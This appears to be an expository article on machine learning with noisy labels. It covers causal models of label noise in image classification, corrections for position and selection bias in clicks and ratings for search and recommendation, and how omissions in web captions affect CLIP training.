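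A later comparison was less favorable to CausalNL. *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning* (Deng, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) used larger networks on CIFAR-10 and measured 64.40% accuracy for CausalNL at 50% artificial noise. This was 9 points above co-teaching, but about 10 points below two methods that model instance-dependent noise without a causal graph. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where human annotators made the mistakes, the paper lists CausalNL at 64.50% and co-teaching alone at 81.84%. If those figures are right, the causal part greatly reduced accuracy on human errors. However, the CausalNL figure needs checking, because the five standard deviations listed for it on human errors are identical to those listed for it on artificial noise, which suggests a copying mistake.

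CausalNL also came without a proof that the clean labels are identifiable. Yao and colleagues argue that modelling the images "encourages" identifiability and leave a formal result to future work. One obstacle, according to Deng and colleagues, is that earlier work had proved that hidden features with a plain normal distribution, like *Z* here, are not identifiable.

### Three ways for a "5" to become a "6"

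Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, start from the sources of error. They take a handwritten 5 that somebody has recorded as a 6, and draw three graphs with a hidden factor *E* (their notation is *Z*):

- *E* disturbs the image. A shadow or a smudge makes the 5 look like a 6, and the annotator records what they see.
- *E* acts on the label only. The image is clear, but the annotator is careless.
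- *E* does both.

Researchers can deliberately create label errors caused by disturbed images. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes a procedure that corrupts clean images with increasing severity, for instance by adding specks that fill the gaps in a digit, and takes the noisy labels from a varied pool of classifiers. Because only the image changes, each additional error can be traced to the corruption. However, the classifiers may not make the same mistakes as people.

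Li and colleagues combine the three graphs by splitting the image into two parts. The noise-resistant part *X*₁, which *E* does not affect, determines the clean label. *E* can influence the noise-sensitive part *X*₂, which contributes to the noisy label. In a photograph of a 5, the overall shape of the strokes might belong to *X*₁ and a smudge to *X*₂.

They then define the causal transition matrix,

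$$P(\tilde{Y} \mid \mathrm{do}(Y), X)$$

which gives the probability of each recorded label if somebody set the clean label from outside while the image stayed the same. The intervention removes the arrow from the image to *Y*, so that the image no longer acts as a common cause of both labels.

Their first theorem states that this matrix is identifiable if one recovers *X*₂. The proof has two steps. Once *Y* is set from outside, *X*₁ has no further influence on the noisy label and drops out. Given *X*₂, setting *Y* then has the same effect as observing it:

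$$P(\tilde{Y} \mid \mathrm{do}(Y), X) = P(\tilde{Y} \mid \mathrm{do}(Y), X_2) = P(\tilde{Y} \mid Y, X_2)$$

According to the second theorem, the effect of *X*₁ on the clean label is identifiable if one recovers *X*₁. In that case, *P*(*Y* | do(*X*₁)) equals *P*(*Y* | *X*₁), and a classifier that uses only *X*₁ is unbiased.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems start from an unobserved part of the image, and the clean label is also unobserved. In the graph of Li and colleagues, every path by which a common cause could link *Y* and *Ỹ* passes through the image, so setting *Y* and observing *Y* give the same probabilities once the image is fixed. Under this graph, the causal matrix therefore equals the true transition matrix, *T*(*x*), although Li and colleagues describe it as an approximation. *T*(*x*) cannot be identified from noisy labels.

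The first theorem would still be useful to someone who knew *X*₂. Suppose that fabric thickness were the only feature that affects how sellers mislabel garments. All garments of the same thickness would then share one transition matrix, so the noise would be class-dependent within each thickness group, and a developer could estimate each group's matrix from anchor points, the examples whose class is certain. But it is difficult to learn from noisy labels that thickness is the right feature, because the same labels could also arise if sellers made no mistakes, in which case no *X*₂ would be needed to explain them.

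In practice, Li and colleagues train networks to extract *X*₁ and *X*₂. A single layer extracts *X*₁, and a classifier predicts *Y* from it. Co-teaching supplies examples whose recorded labels are used as clean labels. Another network produces *X*₂ and receives a higher reward, as in reinforcement learning, when *X*₂ helps predict the recorded label. A penalty pushes predictions of the recorded label from *X*₁ toward equal probability for every class. This penalty conflicts with the graph, in which *X*₁ influences the recorded label through *Y*. If recorded labels are more accurate than random guesses, anything that predicts the correct label also predicts the recorded one to some extent.

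This procedure does not guarantee that the learned parts are the ones in the theorems. When Li and colleagues displayed *X*₁ for CIFAR-10, it preserved outlines and dropped some colour, which is at least plausible. They say their main limitation is relying on partly observed clean labels, and they expect problems at high noise rates.

Their accuracy was nevertheless slightly to clearly higher than CausalNL's on artificial instance-dependent noise:

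| Dataset | Noise | CausalNL | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 40% | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| SVHN | 50% | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 32.1 | 34.4 |

The noise-sensitive part accounts for little of this. Removing it lowered accuracy at 50% noise by about three points on CIFAR-10, to 75.6%, but raised it slightly on SVHN, to 92.9%. On Clothing1M, the full method reached 72.25%, compared with 70.48% without the noise-sensitive part. Li and colleagues list CausalNL at 68.90% on Clothing1M, no better than training without correction, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported 72.24%. If Yao and colleagues' figure is used, the full method and CausalNL have almost identical accuracy on real web labels.

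*MIND* (2026) proves a stronger theorem but requires another assumption. It concerns errors made by models that label data. In its graph, each input determines a hidden error mode, which selects the transition matrix. The matrix is identifiable if each mode has a region of feature space where only that mode operates. These regions extend the idea of anchor points from classes to kinds of error. Raw data may not contain such regions, so the network has to learn features in which they appear.

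### Opposite arrows

CausalNL's causal graph has an arrow from the class to the image, while the graph used by Li and colleagues has the arrow in the opposite direction. Both reported gains on the same datasets.

Yao and colleagues concluded from CausalNL's gains that the class should be a cause of the image in all the datasets on which it did well. The later results undermine that inference, because a method that assumes the image causes the class did at least as well. Both methods train paired networks with co-teaching and add penalties that make individual labels harder to memorise, and the gains may come from these shared features.

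The disagreement is partly about what "clean label" means. If it means the garment's actual class, the causal arrow runs from class to image, because the class existed before the photograph. The arrow runs from image to label if "clean label" means what a careful person would conclude from the photograph. Checked test labels may be closer to this judgment from the photograph, even when developers want the actual class.

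The arrows into the noisy label are just as uncertain. CausalNL assumes an annotator who looks at the image. A seller who writes the text beside a photograph has handled the garment, and its thickness may mislead them whether or not the photograph shows it. That would require an arrow from *Z* to *Ỹ*, which Li and colleagues criticise CausalNL for leaving out. Deng and colleagues draw a third graph for their method, ReIDVAE. This graph splits the hidden features into content, which depends on the class, and style, which doesn't. The noisy label depends on the image and these features, with no direct arrow from the clean label. This makes sense for annotators, who never see the clean label, but a seller may know it.

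### Testing the direction from noisy data

A separate test might determine the causal direction if accuracy cannot. Yao, Zhou and colleagues developed one, RoCA, that works with noisy labels. It checks whether the images alone help to predict the recorded labels, as they should when the data are anticausal.

RoCA first sorts the images into as many clusters as there are labels, without using the labels. It then names the clusters so that they agree with the recorded labels as often as possible. Next, it corrupts the recorded labels at 20 average rates between 0 and 50%, measures how often they disagree with the cluster names at each rate, and fits a straight line to the results. After 30 repetitions, it uses a statistical test to check whether the average slope differs from zero. If it does, RoCA classifies the data as anticausal, and otherwise as causal.

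The arithmetic shows what the slope measures. Suppose that the cluster name for a picture disagrees with its recorded label with probability *r*. Changing the label with probability *ρ*, and choosing evenly among the other *K* − 1 classes, makes the disagreement

$$r + \rho\left(1 - \frac{K r}{K-1}\right)$$

With ten classes, if the cluster names are random guesses, *r* is 0.9, the term in brackets is zero, and extra noise doesn't change the disagreement. If *r* is 0.3, corrupting 30% of the labels raises the disagreement to 0.5.

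The added noise has to vary between pictures because opposite patterns can cancel out. For example, with two classes, the clusters might match every label in one half of the data and none in the other. The average disagreement is then 50%, the same as for guessing, and corrupting labels at a uniform rate would not change it. Corrupting 20% of the labels in the matching half and 40% in the other half lowers it to 40%, which reveals the pattern.

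RoCA therefore detects whether the clusters carry information about the recorded labels, which is not quite the same as detecting causal direction. Consider again the marketplace that calls coats over 100 centimetres "long". If most coats are either about 70 or about 120 centimetres, the clusters will match the labels almost perfectly, and RoCA will classify the data as anticausal even though length determines the label.

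The published results show this kind of error. Yao, Zhou and colleagues ran RoCA on datasets they had classified as causal or anticausal from background knowledge, with ten label-noise settings for each, including no noise. RoCA was right 96.2% of the time on the 13 anticausal datasets but only 51.6% on the six causal ones. The best of the other methods they tried reached 40% on the causal datasets. If the two directions were equally likely, an "anticausal" result from RoCA would be correct only about two-thirds of the time at these rates.

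One of the causal datasets lists symptoms and the corresponding diseases. RoCA classified it as anticausal in all ten versions, which Yao, Zhou and colleagues attribute to a possible hidden common cause. The definition of the label could also explain this result, since a doctor bases the diagnosis on the symptoms, but the disease itself causes them.

The same ambiguity affects the image datasets. RoCA classified CIFAR-10, all the versions of CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M as anticausal, but an appendix to the same paper describes Clothing1M as causal, on the grounds that the image determines its class. The test also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes. The second assumption would fail if sellers mostly confused shirts with coats. For such noise, Yao, Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the clean labels first, which is the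 problem the causal graph was supposed to help with.

### Cleaning labels with pre-trained models

A model trained on other data can provide evidence about a label without any assumption about causal direction. *CLIPCleaner* (Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2024) uses CLIP for this purpose. A language model first writes descriptions of each class, including typical features, and CLIP scores every picture against them. The procedure keeps pictures whose recorded labels fit well by two different criteria, and a separate network trains on those pictures.

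CLIP's scores do not depend on the dataset's noisy labels, so more label noise does not make them less accurate. Their accuracy depends on the descriptions and on how closely the dataset resembles CLIP's training data. Feng and colleagues compared the scores with a classifier trained on CLIP's image features and the noisy labels, and found that the scores became the better way to find clean examples as noise increased.

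On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, ordinary training on the pictures CLIPCleaner selected reached 88.26% accuracy, compared with 75.27% when training on all of them. At the same noise rate, CausalNL had reached 77.53% and Li and colleagues' method 81.04%, but their uncorrected baseline was only 62.45%. It is therefore fairer to compare the share of errors each method removed, which was about 40% for CausalNL and about half for both Li and colleagues' method and CLIPCleaner. By this measure, the newer causal method performs well on this kind of noise.

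Without training on either dataset, CLIP classified 89.97% of CIFAR-10's test pictures correctly but only 39.73% of Clothing1M's, whose categories are more alike. The table compares methods on Clothing1M.

| Method | Year | Uses checked labels for training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | No | 68.88 |
| CausalNL | 2021 | No | 72.24 |
| Causal transition matrix | 2024 | No | 72.25 |
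| CLIPCleaner with DivideMix | 2024 | No | 74.87 |
| ReIDVAE | 2023 | No | 76.55 |
| Closed-loop correction | 2026 | A tenth of those available | 78.17 |
| Closed-loop correction | 2026 | Half of those available | 79.92 |

DivideMix, an established method that treats suspect examples as unlabelled, scored 74.76% without CLIPCleaner, so the cleaning added almost nothing. Feng and colleagues observe that most methods differ little on this dataset and suggest that selecting examples may be the wrong strategy for such similar categories. ReIDVAE, a causal method, has the best result without checked labels, but the training procedures differ too much to attribute that result to its graph.

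The last two rows come from *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026), which uses the checked labels to guide the correction of the noisy ones. With only a tenth of the checked labels, this method exceeded every causal result in the table. Patrini and colleagues also improved their results by fine-tuning on checked labels. A developer who can check a few thousand pictures would probably gain more from doing so than from building a more detailed causal graph.

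Causal methods are further behind on human errors. ReIDVAE reached 86.35% accuracy on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N. ProMix, which selects probably clean examples and gradually expands the set, reached 96.02% when Li and colleagues ran it. Adding their causal method raised this to 96.16% and changed accuracy by between −0.01 and +0.06 points in the other three settings they tried.

More recent cleaning tools also rely on similarity. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, compare an example with others that a trained network represents similarly, and correct its label if it does not fit. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses CLIP to choose the most suitable of several labels attached to an image. *Model the Annotation, Not the Noise* (2026) combines the two lines of work by modelling the annotation step during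 prompt learning, which adapts an image–text model by adjusting its text prompts.

These tools also make the causal assumption that the evidence they use does not share the errors they are meant to correct. CLIP learned from web captions, so if sellers commonly call thick overshirts "coats", it may have learned the same mistake. Its agreement with a seller's label would then not be evidence that the label is right.

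## Clicks as biased labels in search and recommendation

Wrong labels are easier to correct when we know something about how the errors arose. Search engines and recommender systems learn from clicks because expert judgements of relevance are expensive, but clicks are noisy labels. People look at the first few results far more often than at the rest, so a missing click can mean that the result was irrelevant or that nobody saw it. This effect is called position bias. A search engine's logs help to correct for it because they record each click along with the result's position.

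### The examination model

The simplest model assumes that people click on a result exactly when they look at it and find it relevant. For result *d* in position *k*,

$$P(\text{click} \mid d, k) = e_k \times r_d$$

where *e* is the probability that the user looks at the position and *r* is the probability that the result is relevant. Take two results for the same query:

| Result | Position | Probability of a look | Relevance | Click rate |
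|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 0.2 | 18% |
| B | 5 | 30% | 0.5 | 15% |

A ranker trained on raw clicks would keep A above B. Dividing each item's click rate by its probability of being viewed gives 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 for A and 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 for B, which puts B above A.

We can also write the model as a transition matrix for each position, with relevant results in the first row and clicks in the first column:

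$$T_k = \begin{pmatrix} e_k & 1-e_k \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a manageable kind of instance-dependent noise, because the matrix varies only with the position, which the log records.

People also click on irrelevant results by mistake. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, allow for this by supposing that people who look at a result click on it with probability *ε*₊ if it is relevant and *ε*₋ if it is not. Dividing the click rate by the viewing probability then gives

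$$\epsilon_- + (\epsilon_+ - \epsilon_-)\, r_d$$

This no longer equals the relevance, but it still rises with relevance, so the order of the results is correct. The argument requires both probabilities to be the same in every position. If people trust the search engine and click more readily on whatever it puts first, dividing by the viewing probability is not enough.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

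Many queries are too rare for anyone to calculate a click rate for each result. Inverse-propensity weighting avoids this problem by applying the division to individual clicks. ("Propensity" here means the viewing probability.) Let *c* be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The weighted label *c*/*e* has the average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c}{e_k}\right] = \frac{e_k r_d}{e_k} = r_d$$

so it is an unbiased estimate of relevance. In the example, a click in fifth place counts as 3.33 clicks and a click in first place as 1.11. The extra weight makes up for the people who would have clicked on B if they had looked.

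Joachims and colleagues used these weights to train a ranker. They wanted a new system *S* to place relevant results as high as possible, so they minimised the sum of the ranks it gives to them, estimated from *n* logged queries as

$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{clicked } d} \frac{\text{rank of } d \text{ in } S}{e_{k(d)}}$$

where *k*(*d*) is the position in which the old system showed the result. On average, this equals the sum over all relevant results, including those that nobody saw. Results without clicks contribute nothing, so there is no need to decide why a click is missing. However, every relevant result must have some chance of being seen. If the old system never showed it, no weight can recover it.

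The price of removing the bias is a higher variance. For one display of a result,

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{c}{e_k}\right) = \frac{r_d}{e_k} - r_d^2$$

Suppose a result has relevance 0.5 and we want to estimate this with a standard error of 0.05. That takes 100 displays if everyone looks at the result's position, about 570 if 30% do, and almost 20,000 if 1% do. In the last case, each click counts as 100, so a few stray clicks can dominate training. A common remedy is clipping, which raises viewing probabilities below some threshold to that threshold. Clipping reduces variance but brings back some of the bias.

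Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks. A ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved with more data, while the weighted ranker approached the accuracy of one trained on expert ratings. With little data, the ranker trained on raw clicks did better because weighting adds variance.

They then trained both rankers on about 7,200 real clicks from a search engine for scientific articles and merged their results into a single list for live users. The weighted ranker's results attracted more clicks on 95 queries and fewer on 60, with 102 ties.

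### Measuring viewing probabilities with random swaps

The weights require viewing probabilities, which a log does not contain. Joachims and colleagues measured them by swapping the top result with one in a randomly chosen position before showing the page. If A gets clicks from 18% of users in first place and 6% in fifth, then

$$\frac{P(\text{click} \mid \text{A in position 5})}{P(\text{click} \mid \text{A in position 1})} = \frac{e_5\, r_A}{e_1\, r_A} = \frac{0.06}{0.18} = \frac{1}{3}$$

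The relevance of A cancels out, leaving only the ratio of the viewing probabilities. The ratio is enough, because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change which ranker is best.

In causal terms, a swap is an intervention on position. The old ranker normally puts results it scores as relevant near the top, so relevance is a confounder that influences both position and clicks. A random swap removes the arrow from relevance to position, just as pasting in a new background removes the arrow from location to background.

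Swaps make some users' results worse. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) instead uses differences in position already recorded in the logs. When a company has run several rankers, the same result has often appeared in different positions for the same query. The method works if chance determined which ranker a user got. It can fail if a result moved up because of something that also made people more likely to click on it, such as a news event.

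### When logs alone are not enough

Suppose the search engine always shows A first and B fifth. Collecting more clicks would then not show which result is better. The click rates of 18% and 15% fit the viewing probabilities in the example, but they would also fit if 90% of people looked at both positions and B had a relevance of only 0.17, which would make A the better result.

If the old ranker was good, lower results get fewer clicks partly because they are less relevant, which makes the logs easy to misread. Suppose results in first place have an average relevance of 0.5 and those in fifth place 0.25, with viewing probabilities of 90% and 30% as before. The click rates are then 45% and 7.5%, a ratio of six to one, although people look at first place only three times as often. Anyone who attributes the whole drop to viewing will give clicks in fifth place twice the weight they should have.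 *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) uses simulated clicks that closely match the logs of the Chinese search engine Baidu, and their rate falls from 42.3% in first place to 3.9% in tenth.

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly when click logs are enough to identify relevance under the examination model. The condition uses a graph with one point for each position, in which two points are connected if results with the same features have appeared in both positions. Relevance is identifiable, up to a common scale, if and only if every point can be reached from every other. If the points fall into three separate groups, two well-chosen swaps are enough to join them, though each needs many displays to give a reliable click rate. Recording more influences on viewing, such as the clicks on neighbouring results, can make relevance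 harder to identify because it creates more points to connect.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) report in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that similar results can take the place of identical ones. They studied two-tower models, in which one network estimates relevance from a result's features, another estimates the effect of position, and the sum of their outputs predicts the click. If relevance changes smoothly with the features, similar results in different positions are enough to separate the two effects approximately. In their simulations, two-tower models recovered the true position bias even when the clicks came from a strong ranker that never changed its order.

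A strong old ranker is therefore not a problem in itself, but it became one when the model was wrong. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke let the old ranker use 136 features but gave the new model only 100 of them. This made the estimates of position bias wrong, and the error grew as the old ranker's order became less random. Such a mismatch is probably common in practice, since a company's past rankings may reflect business rules that nobody wrote down.

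### The test on Baidu's search logs

Most evidence for these corrections came from simulated clicks, which follow whatever model the researchers chose. Baidu allowed a more realistic test by releasing logs of 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and expert relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. In the original experiments on this dataset, four correction methods did no better overall than training on raw clicks. But those experiments had problems, and even a random order scored higher than every trained ranker.

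Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the test more carefully in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*. They removed the placeholder documents that made up over 20% of the data, estimated the position bias from the logs and tuned each method separately. They trained small rankers on about 1.8 million sessions, using features from a BERT language model that they had trained on Baidu's clicks. The scores below are discounted cumulative gain, which sums the expert ratings of the top ten results, with less weight for lower positions.

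| Training method | Raw clicks | With correction for position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66, depending on the correction |
| Compares all results on a page | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| LambdaRank, which compares pairs of results | 8.23 | 8.22 |

A random order scored 6.69. The training method mattered much more than the correction, and inverse-propensity weighting gave the lowest score in the first row. All the rankers also scored lower than BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, which scored 9.54 without any tuning. Even rankers that received the BM25 score as an input did worse than BM25 alone.

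Hager and colleagues also applied the corrections while training language models from scratch, where the effects were larger but inconsistent. For models that score each result separately, a two-tower correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, while inverse-propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30, worse than random. The best language model scored 8.48 and was trained on raw clicks.

The data contained position bias. Four methods of estimating it gave similar results, and the corrected rankers predicted clicks better than the uncorrected ones. But the correction didn't bring their rankings closer to the experts' judgments, possibly because users and experts want different things. Another possible reason is that the logs covered only the top ten results, whereas the experts rated documents from the top thousand candidates. The training data therefore included few truly irrelevant documents,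 which could also explain why word matching did well.

Another possible explanation was the strength of Baidu's old ranker. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (de Haan and Hager, 2024) tested two remedies for confounding by the old ranker. One was a backdoor adjustment, which averages over the confounder as in the earlier formula for backgrounds and locations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order, a ranker trained on raw clicks scored 0.366, an ordinary two-tower model 0.375, and the two remedies 0.369 and 0.366. Neither remedy beat the ordinary two-tower model, which is evidence against this explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the backdoor adjustment was developed for a different correction method. A ranker trained on a much smaller set of expert ratings scored 0.539.

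The Baidu results do not contradict the live test by Joachims and colleagues, in which users' clicks decided the winner. Inverse-propensity weighting estimates what people would click on if they looked at every result. Those estimates need not agree with expert ratings, and on Baidu's data the agreement seems to be weak.

### Ratings missing by choice

Recommender systems have a similar problem with ratings. People mostly watch and rate movies they expect to like, so low ratings are underrepresented, which is a form of selection bias. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) compare recommending a movie to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, we observe the outcome only for the people who received the treatment.

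"Recommendations as Treatments" demonstrates the effect on a set of movie ratings with all the missing entries filled in. About 5% of the ratings were then revealed, with a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four-star or five-star rating. One system wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star movies. Another wrongly predicted five stars for the same number of four-star movies, which is a much less serious mistake. The table shows the average error in stars.

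| System | True error | Estimated from revealed ratings | Estimated with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts five stars for some one-star movies | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicts five stars for some four-star movies | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimate ranks the worse system higher because that system makes its errors on movies that people rarely rate. Dividing each error by the probability that the rating appears corrects the ranking, for the same reason that it works with clicks.

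These probabilities are harder to obtain than viewing probabilities. A result's position is in the log, but the chance that someone rates a movie depends on the rating itself, which is missing when they don't. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{observed} \mid \text{rating } r) = \frac{P(r \mid \text{observed})\, P(\text{observed})}{P(r)}$$

The terms in the numerator come from the collected ratings, but *P*(*r*), the share of all items that would get rating *r*, has to be estimated from a random sample. Schnabel and colleagues estimated it for a Yahoo music dataset using 5% of its 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. Weighting lowered the mean squared error on the other 95% from 1.89 to 0.99.

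On a smaller dataset of coat ratings, they used recorded features such as age group and coat type, instead of a random sample, to predict which coats people would rate. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller improvement to the lack of a random sample, but using recorded features requires the stronger assumption that no unrecorded taste affects both which coats people rate and how they rate them. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that random ratings are costly and therefore few, and describes methods that use them to correct weights learned from self-selected ratings. The random ratings have much the same role as a small set of checked labels in image classification.

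### Corrections in rankers built on foundation models

Developers have applied these corrections to newer systems. *LLM4Rec* (2025) describes a recommender, based on a large language model, which divides each training error by the estimated probability that the user interacted with the item. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) instead describes a method that looks for the training examples responsible for a bias, such as a preference for popular items, and removes their estimated influence from the trained model.

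*Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) corrects position bias without weights. It uses a control function, which adds terms from a first model to a second one to account for the confounding. This method doesn't need viewing probabilities or random swaps, but it requires some assumption about how positions arise instead.

Language models can now judge relevance directly, which raises the question of whether developers still need clicks. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* by fine-tuning ERNIE 3.0, a pre-trained Chinese language model, on clicks and on labels from a language model. The clicks came from 18 days of logs from the search engine Sogou, with about 260,000 training queries, and the researchers tried several corrections for click bias. The language model Qwen2.5-32B rated the same search results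 from 0 to 4. It rated 2.6 million results in under eight hours on eight graphics processors.

Experts had rated the results of about 2,000 other queries for evaluation. The table shows how well each ranker ordered the top three results, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Training labels | All queries | Frequent | Middle | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 0.710 | 0.866 | 0.693 | 0.668 |
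| Clicks corrected for position bias only | 0.707 | 0.879 | 0.682 | 0.667 |
| Clicks with backdoor adjustment | 0.713 | 0.888 | 0.696 | 0.665 |
| Clicks with gradient reversal | 0.715 | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.668 |
| Language model's ratings | 0.757 | 0.869 | 0.780 | 0.691 |

Gradient reversal prevents the model of viewing from learning relevance. Like the backdoor adjustment, it addresses confounding by the old ranker. Both methods helped a little where correcting for position alone did not, which differs from what de Haan and Hager found on Baidu's public data. But they improved on raw clicks by at most half a point overall, while switching to the language model's ratings added more than four points.

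The corrected clicks kept an advantage on frequent queries. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on a private Baidu dataset, where gradient reversal scored 0.583 on frequent queries and the language model's ratings scored 0.578, but the ratings scored higher on other queries. They argue that nearly all the top results for a frequent query match its words, so users choose by quality and authority. Clicks reflect these qualities, but a language model reading the text can miss them. Rare queries have few clicks to learn from. When they weighted the two kinds of labels by query frequency, ranking improved at every frequency.

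They also added documents they had checked by hand and found irrelevant. Rankers trained on clicks were worse at rejecting these than rankers trained on the language model's ratings. The click-trained rankers improved when their training data included some irrelevant documents. The sample was only ten documents, but the result supports the idea that the rankers in the Baidu test had seen too few irrelevant pages.

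Two features of the experiment may make the language model look better than it is. It followed the same rating guidelines as the experts whose ratings determined the scores, whereas users clicked for their own reasons. It also received the results in the order the old search engine had shown them. Language models can be sensitive to order, so its ratings may contain some position bias too.

A language model can also help to correct clicks instead of replacing them. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, used one to estimate viewing probabilities without swaps for Viator, a site that sells travel experiences. GPT-4o-mini scored the relevance of the results for 8,439 logged searches from 0 to 100. Petrov and colleagues then compared click rates in different positions among results with the same score *s*:

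$$\frac{e_k}{e_1} = \frac{P(\text{click} \mid s, k)}{P(\text{click} \mid s, 1)}$$

This method applies the swap formula to equally scored results instead of a single result that moves. Viator shows its results in a grid, and in the second row the estimated viewing probability rose by about 10% from the third column to the fourth, which a simple decline with position would miss. A ranker trained with the new weights matched the existing one on the standard measure and beat it by about 2% on a measure that emphasises bookings from lower positions. Petrov and colleagues had not yet tested it on live users.

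The method assumes that, among results with the same score, position is unrelated to relevance. To check this, Petrov and colleagues estimated the viewing probabilities separately for results with excellent, good and fair scores, and the three curves almost coincided. This supports the assumption, but the curves would also coincide if the assumption failed to the same degree in all three groups. For example, if Viator's old ranker favoured tours with good reviews and the language model ignored reviews, tours in the top positions would be more appealing than lower-ranked tours with the same score. The estimates would then overstate how much more often people look at the top positions, and the error could be detected only by randomly swapping results.

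## Captions that omit or misstate what an image shows

A caption can label many properties of an image at once, whereas a click labels only the relevance of a single result. The caption may give, for example, the objects in the image, their colour and number, and the background, and it can omit or misstate some of these while getting the others right. What an image–text model such as CLIP learns about a property depends on whether the captions mention it and describe it correctly.

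### Training by contrast

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs collected from the internet. CLIP has two networks, called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the other turns a text into a representation of the same length.

Each training step takes a batch of *K* pairs and compares every image with every caption. As *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains, training raises the similarity of the *K* matching pairs and lowers the similarity of the *K*² − *K* mismatched ones. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, divided by a constant called the temperature, the loss is

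$$-\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image *i*, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption *i*, out of all the images. In a batch of two pairs, similarities of 2 for the matches and 0 for the mismatches give the right caption a probability of 0.88. Encoders that couldn't tell the two images apart would give it 0.5. Real batches are much larger. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) used batches of 32,768 pairs, each with more than a billion mismatched pairings.

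In the earlier example, a picture of a red sailing boat with a dog on deck has the caption "Our new boat". Detecting the boat helps the image encoder match the picture with its caption, which lowers the loss. The hull's colour doesn't help, because the owner of a blue boat could have written the same caption. If the encoder did record the colour, the image's representation would contain something that the caption's representation cannot match, and the loss would tend to be higher.

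After training, developers can use the model as a classifier without further examples, which is called zero-shot classification. They compare an image with the name of each class and choose the most similar name.

### What people leave out

People write captions for readers who can usually see the picture or already know what it is about. Li and colleagues reproduce a web caption that gives only the species, "Western Kingbird", for a photograph of a small grey and yellow bird on a branch. The captions in their source, a collection of 1.3 billion image-text pairs called DataComp-1B, averaged about ten words. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes raw web captions as mostly alt text, search-engine keywords and passing remarks, which tend to concern the context more than the visible content.

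Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that these omissions are systematic. People give only as much information as the occasion calls for. They write "a cat and a dog" even when the cat is on the left, since mentioning the position would suggest that it mattered. They rarely count the people in a crowd, and they don't list the animals that are absent. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion image-caption pairs, for words of position, number, negation and time, and then checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions really describe a spatial relation, whereas the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

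To test whether such facts are missing because they are hard to put into words, Kamath and colleagues also asked paid annotators to caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, an established dataset of photographs with human captions, two captions contained a negation and two described what came before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. The annotators could evidently supply the information, and had left it out because the instructions didn't ask for it.

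### A model of how captions arise

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, turn this into a causal model of image–caption pairs. It has three groups of hidden variables:

- The shared properties *s* are those that both an image and a text can express, such as shape, size and colour.
- The image-only factors *m*ₓ, such as camera noise, affect the picture and never the text.
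- The text-only factors *m*ₜ, such as tone, affect the text and never the picture.

The image-only and text-only factors are independent of each other and of the shared properties. The shared properties can influence one another in any way.

The image shows all the shared properties. The caption mentions only a subset *M* of them, and within *M* there is a smaller subset *E* that captions sometimes get wrong. The rest of *M* is the reliable set *R*. In symbols (simplified from theirs),

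$$x = g_x(s, m_x), \qquad t = g_t(\tilde{s}_M, m_t), \qquad R = M \setminus E$$

where *s̃* is the version of the properties that goes into the text. It equals *s* on the reliable properties and contains random errors on the others.

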